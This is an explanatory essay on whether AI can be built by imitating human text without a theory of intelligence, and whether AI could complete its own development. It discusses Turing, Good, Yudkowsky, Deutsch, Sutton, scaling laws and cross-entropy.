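# Building AI by imitation without a theory of intelligence, and whether AI can take the last step itself

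## What does it mean to build intelligence by imitation, and to leave the last step to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or driving a car. The companies behind the leading systems of 2026 gathered an enormous amount of human writing and trained programs to reproduce it, without first settling what intelligence is or how people come by it. An engineer could instead work out what intelligence is first, then design a machine on those principles.

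A second idea often goes with this one. Copying people may stop short of general intelligence, the ability to learn and do almost any cognitive task a person can. But if copying yields systems that can do AI research, those systems might find whatever is still missing. The final leap is that missing part, when the plan is for AI rather than people to supply it.

This plan raises three separate questions: whether imitation can produce general ability, whether AI can carry out AI research, and whether that research would speed itself up. People who argue about the plan tend to treat these as one question, but the answers can differ. For instance, AI systems might do competent research without progress getting any faster from one generation of systems to the next.

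### Behaviour, mechanism and process

An engineer can copy behaviour using only a record of what somebody did, such as text, the moves of strong chess players, or the motions of a robot arm that a person steered through a task. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce such records. In its simplest version, behaviour cloning, the system predicts the demonstrator's next action from the situation the demonstrator was in, and training corrects its wrong predictions.

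An older essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, compares two machines that learn to sweep by watching. The first watches a person sweep a room and repeats roughly the same strokes, so it fails if somebody moves the furniture. The second watches a lot of sweeping and works out how to sweep a room it has never seen. Both learned from behaviour alone, but only the second picked up a method. Much of the dispute over imitation is about how far training on records of behaviour produces methods rather than replays.

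Copying the mechanism means copying the organ that produces the behaviour. The most literal version is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Building one requires a map of the brain's wiring and of what each part does locally, but its makers might still have no idea why the whole arrangement thinks.

An engineer might also imitate evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer. This would mean making many variants of a program on a computer, keeping those that do best, varying them again and repeating. The result need not resemble a human brain or human behavior in any way.

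### What a theory of intelligence would add

A theory of intelligence explains what intelligence is and how it works, well enough that people can use it to design a system or predict what a system will do. A builder who doesn't know mechanics may get a sound bridge by copying an existing one stone by stone, but would have to build a bridge with twice the span to find out whether the design still holds. An engineer who knows mechanics can calculate the answer beforehand.

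The best-known attempt at a formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who began from the complaint that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". They collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and gets signals back, and one of those signals is a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

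$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. This weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

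The formula can be used to compare agents without testing them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, and the machine can do nothing in the others. A simple program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. The perfect agent under this definition is the one Hutter had earlier named AIXI. At every step, it weighs all the environments it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

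But no computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula describes an ideal and doesn't tell an engineer how to build an intelligent machine. Eighteen years later, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still finds no consensus definition of intelligence, and it rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the formula's weights depend. Whether anybody needs a theory to build an intelligent machine is a separate question.

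### How a machine learns from examples

A neural network is a program made of many small units. The roboticist Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, describes a unit that takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit is used to detect cats in pictures. It receives 1 for pointed ears and 0.5 for something like whiskers, and its weights are 2 and −1. The sum is 1.5, which the usual squeezing function turns into 0.818, a fairly confident yes. Real networks stack such units in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

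The units in a neural network were partly inspired by nerve cells, but Brooks thinks the resemblance is very loose and traces it to what biologists believed around 1948. A neural network is therefore a poor example of copying the brain's mechanism.

Gradient descent sets the weights. Suppose the picture does show a cat, so the right output was 1. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a slight change would reduce the error, and how steeply the error would fall. The procedure then moves every weight a small step in that direction. In the example, if the error is half the squared gap and the step size is 1, the weight on ears rises to about 2.03 and the weight on whiskers to about −0.99, which raises the output from 0.818 to 0.823. Each correction is tiny, but training repeats it over millions of examples. Engineers choose the network's size, the examples and the measure of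 error, but not the weights, which is why they can build a network that works without being able to explain how it does so.

Next-token prediction applies the same procedure to writing. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given "She put the kettle on the", a network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, perhaps 60% to "stove", 5% to "shelf" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". Gradient descent then raises the probability of the token the writer used by reducing a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.5 if the network gave the token 60% and about 3 if it gave 5%, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains each next token. This is behaviour cloning with the writer as the demonstrator, the text so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. A language model trained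 only this way is called a base model.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs no demonstrator. It trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour that scores well more likely. Legg and Hutter give a simple example, the Two Coins Game. In each round a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, and a guess of none or two wins a quarter of the time. A learner that starts with random guesses and favours whichever has paid best will settle on one head. If the coins are then bent so that each lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and the learner switches to guessing two after some losses. A behaviour-cloning system trained on a player who had seen only fair coins would keep guessing one head and win 18% of the time.

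The developers of all the leading AI systems in 2026 start with a base model trained by imitation, then train it further in a stage called post-training. This stage relies largely on reinforcement learning, using tasks where a program or a person can score the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from giving systems more computing power when they are used. Earlier gains had come mostly from larger models and more data. An impressive result from a current system is therefore weak evidence of what imitation can do by itself.

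### Turing's child machine and Good's last invention

The ideas of building intelligence by imitation and leaving the last step to AI are both older than the methods now used to pursue them. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to decide which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The game thus made likeness to human behaviour the standard of success. Turing granted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and so fail. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it would not matter if a machine could be built to pass.

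Turing estimated that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would have needed fifty years to fill it. So he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

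Turing expected rewards and punishments to do part of the teaching, but he saw that they carry very little information. A child who had to discover a whole poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it, so the pupil also needs a language in which to take instruction. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, much as people who train neural networks are today.

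The idea of handing the work over to the machine comes mainly from the statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces a first version to a 1959 paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. Researchers would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Its education would combine demonstration with reinforcement, and later talk with reinforcement, which is close to the mixture developers use now. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

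Good also described how it might fail. Machines might be extremely useful for finding information, translating and even composing, while most of their work looked uninspired beside that of gifted people. Human geniuses would then have to break through this ceiling. He bet that no such ceiling existed, but gave no argument.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that later writers quote. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a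 condition that Gizmodo restores to the passage.

Good thought that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The present strategy keeps his second step but does not require this understanding for the first.

### The two-step strategy and its three forms

The strategy is to train systems by imitation until they can do AI research, then have them do the remaining research, including the search for whatever imitation did not provide.

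For the two-step strategy to work, AI has to become skilled at research before imitation stops producing progress. If the missing ingredient is something that good research requires, such as a sense of which problems are worth a year's work, then the second step cannot begin. In 2018, Brooks mocked the expectation that AI will take over its own development as soon as it reaches human level, since nobody who predicted this had any idea how to reach human level. His objection applies fully to Good's version but only partly to the two-step strategy, because a system might become useful in research while it still falls short of people in many other ways.

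How much the second step demands of AI depends on what is missing. In the weak form of the final leap, AI speeds up human researchers, who would have made the leap without it. AI already helps in this way. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

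In the middle form, AI does the research and people direct it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

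In the strong form, AI finds an idea that people could not. The strategy needs this form only if general intelligence depends on such an idea. If human researchers could find the idea, but only slowly, the weak form may be enough.

The term "recursive self-improvement", which describes AI systems helping to build better AI systems that then help more, tends to hide these differences. Some companies use it for any contribution AI makes to the next model, others only for a process with no people in it. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs of it in the loose sense that AI is accelerating AI development, which can be true while a process without people remains entirely hypothetical.

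Working without human direction is not enough for the strong form either. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that could set its own questions, but such a system might still discover only what its human colleagues would have discovered. The source of the ideas is a better guide. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), the OpenAI researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed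 all the ideas they named to people. In the conversations, Codex did a little more than carry out instructions, but the researchers did not claim that they would have been unable to come up with the ideas themselves.

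## Can intelligence be built before it is understood?

Turing expected the teacher of his child machine to know very little about what went on inside it, and this did not worry him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in a December 2008 blog post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", that such ignorance was the field's main problem. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the post with a reply by the economist Robin Hanson.

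### Yudkowsky's flying machine

The post opens with a man asking Yudkowsky whether he uses neural networks, which the man finds wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky says he emphatically does not, and that people's ignorance of how a program works cannot be what makes it work. The man then suggests copying the brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replies that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that birds somehow do it. He says a builder needs the concept of lift to see how something could fly without being much like a bird.

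He goes on to list five ways in which people hope to get around the problem:

- run the best available neural network on a computer as fast as the brain
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough to think
- type in an enormous number of common-sense facts
- scan a brain and duplicate its parts
- rerun evolution on a computer

He grants that either duplicating a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, though evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. He doesn't say the same of the other three approaches.

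His argument comes to this:

1. A builder is entitled to expect a design to work only if he can say how its parts would produce the result.
2. For an intelligent machine, that takes an understanding of how intelligence works.
3. People who put their trust in computing power, or in a likeness to the brain, do not have that understanding.
4. So they are not entitled to expect intelligence from their machines, and if they got it anyway, they could not predict what it would do.

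Yudkowsky compares people who try to build AI without a theory of intelligence to alchemists, who memorized what acids do to various substances but could not have explained why any recipe should yield gold. Once chemists understood matter, the work became much easier, and they could tell which projects were hopeless.

The argument assumes that only an account of the parts can justify an expectation, which is too strict. Doctors had very good reason to expect aspirin to bring down a fever for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, because they had seen it happen. But a track record only supports expecting more of the same, and in 2008 neural networks had no record of anything like general ability. Yudkowsky could fairly say that their admirers were guessing, but that gave him no reason to think the guess was wrong.

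Hanson replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering its details. If AI depended on deep insights, he said, people should ask how often such insights come and how many AI would need. He had looked for a series of powerful new designs in AI research and found the same few ideas recycled, in systems "starved for content". Elsewhere in the debate he said that a machine would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Training on human writing roughly does this, although Hanson also admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody will find them in a reasonable time.

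### Deutsch's missing philosophy

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computation, thought that AI researchers needed philosophy more than they needed computer science or neuroscience. His essay "Creative Blocks", which Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, makes an argument with these steps:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that a physical object does. Brains are physical objects, so a program with general intelligence is possible.
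2. What sets people apart from everything else known is that they create new explanations.
3. They do this by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper held. They do not extract explanations from experience, and nobody can pour explanations into them by instruction.
4. Nobody can program an ability without first working out what it consists of, and for this ability that is a task for the theory of knowledge.
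5. So general AI has to wait for progress in philosophy.

The full essay adds a reason for the fourth step, quoted in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Creative blocks*. Deutsch held that programmers cannot specify this ability the way they specify everything else programs do. A programmer can say exactly what a payroll program should print for each employee, but nobody can list in advance the explanations a good physicist should come up with.

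He scorned the methods that later succeeded. He wrote that thinking of general AI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was like treating infectious disease by balancing the bodily humours. But he thought a single idea might be all that was missing. He reasoned that people can create explanations and apes cannot, so the recipe for this ability must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

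With machine learning, a programmer does not have to work out what an ability consists of before building it. Engineers train networks to predict the next token, using gradient descent to set the weights, and the resulting networks can translate and summarize even though nobody specified how to do either. Evolution also produced creative people with no philosophical theory of creativity to guide it.

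A participant in the same LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks* objected that creativity must be some form of search, guided by experience with similar problems. If so, programmers already know how to write Popper's procedure of generating candidates, testing them and discarding the failures. Deutsch could answer that a search needs a test, and that nobody knows how to write a general test for good explanations of things not yet understood.

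His argument has held up better against language models than Yudkowsky's has, because he required more of a machine, namely that it create new explanations. People have built machines that converse well and write working software without needing a philosophical breakthrough, but a machine can do both without creating a new explanation of anything.

### Steam engines and wings

Engineers have often built a machine long before anybody could explain it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine by 1712. James Watt made it far more efficient in the 1760s, after he experimented on a model and found that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder at every stroke. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824, when he still believed that heat was a fluid, and physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

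The theory let engineers calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine, which they could not learn by tinkering. No engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 degrees), the limit is about 21%. Watt's engines reached a few percent. He could see that each new engine was more efficient than the last, but he had no way to know how much more improvement was possible.

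A builder can even succeed with the wrong theory. The Montgolfier brothers, who launched the first hot-air balloons in 1783, thought smoke provided the lift, so they burned straw and wool to make plenty of it.

Yudkowsky's example of the Wright brothers is more complicated than he made it. In 1901 their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Their formula multiplied the wing's area by the square of the airspeed, by a number for the wing's shape and angle, and by a constant that engineers had taken to be 0.005 since the eighteenth century. The brothers built a small wind tunnel, measured up to two hundred model wings, and worked out from their glider flights that the constant was nearer 0.0033, which meant the old value had inflated every prediction by half. They used their own tables of measurements to design the glider of 1902 and the powered aircraft of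 1903. They did this without the theory that explains a wing's lift by the circulation of air around it, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were working out in the same years.

The Wrights had a concept of lift, as Yudkowsky said a builder must. It consisted of a formula and a set of measurements, which were enough to build a plane that flew, though the Wrights could not have explained why the numbers came out as they did.

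The comparison with AI fails in one respect. Like developers of language models, Watt and the Wrights lacked a general theory, but they knew what every part of their machines was for, while the developers cannot say what most parts of their models do. Plant breeding is a closer match. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years by choosing which seeds to sow, without knowing anything about genes.

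### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

In 1997, a machine beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions. It prevailed over the approach of researchers who had tried to capture how good players think, and who, Sutton recalls, "were not good losers". The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Computer vision researchers once programmed machines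 to look for edges and cylinders, but have since abandoned those methods.

Sutton thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher whose computer never improved would do well to build in whatever people know about the problem. But suppose this knowledge helps as much as a computer ten times faster would, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. A rival who relies on computing power alone will catch up in less than seven years and keep improving. The built-in knowledge does not improve, and it often makes the program too complicated to benefit from a faster machine.

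In the essay, Sutton objects to building in people's ideas about what minds contain, such as notions of space or objects, because he considers that content endlessly complex. Researchers often cite the essay as if it showed that nobody needs to understand anything, but somebody still has to invent the methods that search and learn. Sutton notes that vision networks kept convolution, which makes a network look for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture. Convolution came from a human insight about images. A theory of how learning works would be compatible with his lesson.

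The essay is also awkward support for imitation. Sutton wants systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a network trained on most of what people have written contains a great deal of what they have discovered.

The economist Brad DeLong, reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks which problems the lesson applies to. Sutton does not mention that in all his examples a computer can easily score the result, such as whether a program won a game or transcribed a word correctly. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a research question is worth asking, so the record in chess and speech is only modest evidence about machines that are supposed to do science.

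### Scaling laws

By 2020 developers had something much like the Wrights' tables. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. With enough data, the results followed a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

L is the average logarithmic penalty per token. N is the number of weights in the network, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. Fitting the curve to the results gives an N_c of about 8.8 × 10¹³ and an α of about 0.076.

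The formula gives a penalty of 2.83 for a network with 100 million weights and 2.38 for one with a billion. This means the smaller network typically gives the right token a probability of about 6%, and the larger one about 9%. Every further tenfold increase in weights cuts the penalty by another 16%. The penalty follows similar curves when developers add data or computing power.

A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a line to their results and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. GPT-4's 2023 technical report says that OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final penalty this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

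Developers also use the curves to design models, and the curves can mislead them. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power on larger networks. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. For two years, developers had been building their models too large because of a badly measured curve, much as the Wrights had relied on a bad constant. In both cases, better measurement corrected the error without a deeper theory.

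Researchers have proposed explanations of why the curve is a power law, but developers began using it without waiting for one. The curve is also not a theory of intelligence. It predicts only the average penalty, not which abilities will appear as that penalty falls. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict. Like Watt, a developer who follows the curve sees steady improvement without knowing whether ability has a limit or where that limit is.

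### What became of the 2008 argument

Developers had no theory of intelligence in 2008 and still have none, but they have built systems that converse fluently, write software and carry out some research tasks under human direction. Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagree about whether this refutes its argument.

The objection is older than the present systems. *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which MinibearRex posted on LessWrong in December 2012, summarizes an earlier piece as arguing that actual progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. A commenter replied that machine learning routinely produced programs that nobody understood and that beat the alternatives. Two months earlier, a neural network had won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin.

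Much in the text supports reading it as a failed forecast about capability. The remark about the flying machine concerns getting off the ground at all, not landing safely. In another exchange in the same book, Yudkowsky told Hanson that the first system could not leave out Bayes' rule (a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence), causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what) or modus ponens (the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B"). He meant working procedures, not written statements of the rules. But developers of language models built in none of these, so the models acquired any such reasoning in training.

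Other readers take the post as a warning about safety. When the man in the dialogue says that neural networks solve problems, Yudkowsky doesn't deny it, but replies that not knowing how your AI works is bad and that whoever built such a system could not predict any good outcome from it. He also concedes that the belief that people can build AI without understanding it is "not necessarily false".

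The post makes both claims, and its guidance on what would work was wrong. Anyone who followed it in 2008 would have avoided neural networks, the method behind every leading system of 2026. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities or dates, which makes the post easy to defend in hindsight, but his tone suggests he didn't think neural networks had a good chance. His warning about safety didn't depend on the forecast. If anything, it matters more now, because people have built the opaque systems he worried about.

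Nobody has yet built a machine that most researchers would agree is generally intelligent, so doing that may still require a theory of intelligence. This is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Deutsch made, since both expected the lack of understanding to stop progress far earlier than it has.

### Knowing the recipe without knowing the result

People who say that "nobody understands" neural networks and people who call this nonsense are often talking about different things. The blog post *Do we understand how neural networks* points out that engineers understand the mathematics for making networks and could not make them otherwise. Somebody has to write the code that stacks the matrices, runs gradient descent and defines the penalty.

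Some people at AI companies say that trained systems are poorly understood. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as guessing that people understand maybe 3% of how neural networks work. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

A network that plays chess shows the difference. Its makers know that they trained it to choose good moves, and they can write out every multiplication it performs. But they may not know whether it recognizes positions it has seen before or calculates ahead, or how far ahead it calculates. This matters to an opponent, because a network that calculates only three moves ahead will fall for a trap that takes four.

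Developers did not need a theory of intelligence, or an understanding of the trained system, to give AI the abilities it has now. But nobody has shown that they could do without understanding the training method. Progress came from people who knew how to compute the effect of each weight on the error, which network designs would train reliably, and how to divide computing power between network size and data. Engineers know exactly how each step of training changes the weights, but much less about why the finished network works so well on text that wasn't in its training data.

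Yudkowsky now accepts much of this. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the book's website, says that the field advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs, while attempts to understand intelligence itself failed for years. But Yudkowsky and Soares insist that intelligence can be understood in principle, and they give four reasons.

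People who declare something beyond science have a terrible record. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still believed that life involved a force beyond physics and chemistry. Intelligence shows signs of an underlying order, because brains that evolved to chip stone axes can also design nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own principles, people would have had to evolve a separate brain area for designing reactors. Human minds are also regular in ways that nobody has yet put into a theory. Your mother can predict your behavior better than any formal model of the brain can, and some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word.

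Their fourth reason, which they consider the most important, is that scientists have already made some progress. They cite the mathematics of weighing a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit to the evidence, which includes the weighting by program length in Legg and Hutter's formula. They also cite Deep Blue, whose code people can read and explain line by line. These examples show that people can understand parts of intelligence, but Deep Blue, which only plays chess, is weaker evidence that understanding leads to general ability.

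Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT might remain poorly understood even after decades of study, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places in the network. But they note that people understand fire even though nobody can predict which ember will float off a burning log first. Likewise, Ribbonfarm's *Here's why we don't understand heavier-than-air flight* (2021) explains that the physics of fluids tracks energy, mass and momentum and ignores almost everything else about the fluid. Nobody knows whether intelligence has a similarly short list of quantities that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say their book's main argument doesn't depend on the answer, but they care about it because they think people will need a mature science of intelligence before they can safely build machines smarter than themselves.

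## Why does learning to predict human text produce general ability?

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token, yet base models can translate, summarize and write working programs. Part of the explanation is that a network can hardly predict sufficiently varied text very well without learning a good deal about what people are writing about. Researchers have had to look inside networks to find out how much a particular one has learned.

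### What the penalty measures

The penalty is a negative logarithm, and it is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The penalty is then 1 bit for a token that the network gave a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits for one that it gave 1/4. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy.

Suppose people who write "She put the kettle on the" continue with "stove" half the time, "hob" a quarter of the time and "table" a quarter of the time. A network that gives exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. No network can do better, because the writers themselves vary. If a network instead gives "table" 50% and the other two words 25% each, its average penalty is 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits come from its own error. In general,

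$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p(x) is the true probability that x comes next, given the text so far, and q(x) is the network's estimate. H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty in the text itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount the network's error adds to the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the network's probabilities are exactly right. The network's weights have no effect on H(p), so gradient descent can lower the average only by making the network's probabilities more accurate.

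Suppose a text contains "4,817 + 2,596 = 7,413" and the network has to predict the final 3. Apart from writers' slips, the entropy here is close to zero. A network that cannot add and spreads its guess evenly over the ten digits incurs a penalty of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while one that can add and gives the right digit a probability of 99% incurs about 0.01 bits. Memorizing sums doesn't help much, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and most of them never appear in the training text. A procedure for adding lowers the penalty on all of them.

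The same is true of text that isn't about numbers. A medical case report gives a patient's symptoms, then the test results, then the diagnosis. A network that has learned which diseases cause which symptoms will predict the diagnosis better, in this report and thousands of others, than one that has learned only the style of medical journals and so spreads its probability over many diseases. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

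But the incentive can be extremely weak. If one token in a million is a digit like the one above, learning to add lowers the average penalty by about three millionths of a bit. Learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases lowers it far more. The formula also describes only which network would score best, and gradient descent may never find it.

### Is it harder to predict a writer than to be one?

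Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) against the common assumption that a network trained on human writing can't be more capable than the people who wrote it. He uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its language models, for all models of this type.

He points out that the Internet probably contains lists in which the product of two prime numbers comes before the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a network that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 before it can predict 89. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists writing a paper only have to report how their experiment came out, while a network predicting the text has to work out the result beforehand. A person may spend an hour writing a rap verse that the network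 has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

Yudkowsky also uses the example of human error. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing them very well. He compares the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone person without being as error-prone herself. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, and adds that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

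He is right that a network that predicted text as well as the best human guesser would still be penalized for its remaining errors, and gradient descent would keep reducing them. So training on text written by people does not by itself limit the network to the human level.

This doesn't show that any network will exceed human ability. Yudkowsky concedes that GPTs will not factor large numbers. When a text gives a product followed by its two prime factors, the product determines the factors, so their entropy is zero and the whole penalty counts as the network's error, but no feasible network can remove it. If the primes came first, the network would only have to multiply, so the difficulty also depends on the order of the text. In a results section, the outcome depends partly on chance, so no predictor can remove the whole penalty.

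Commenters on the post also objected to the phrase "harder than being a human" because it compares predicting text nearly perfectly with living only as well as an ordinary person does. One suggested specifying a standard of performance whenever tasks are compared. Predicting what reaches your retina well enough to get through the day is easier than predicting the Internet almost perfectly, but this is little evidence of which task is harder at the same standard.

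Training on text is imitation learning, and the post's title is misleading if it suggests otherwise. The post is about how much ability good imitation can require. To generate text with a trained network, a program draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A commenter on *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors* defends the word "simulator" for a network used this way, quoting an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Such a network reproduces the mistakes it has learned to predict, so whether it can outperform the people it learned from is a further question.

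### Block's table

In principle, a machine could hold a sensible conversation with no thinking at all. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. For those replies, they might use whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

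Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant moves are not evidence of his own intelligence.

A language model cannot be a table like this, with the Internet in place of the programmers, because there are too many possible sentences to store. If it were, we could learn nothing about its own abilities from its answers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words. A network with a trillion weights would cover only one in 10⁶⁸ of them, even if each weight could store a whole string. Most of the strings are nonsense, but if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁴⁰ sensible ones, far more than the network could store. So a network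 that responds sensibly to sentences nobody has written before has to work out its responses in some way.

Block knew that his machine was too big to build, and he estimated the number of strings for an hour's conversation at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. But he was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible answers, and he said his argument required only that the machine be logically possible.

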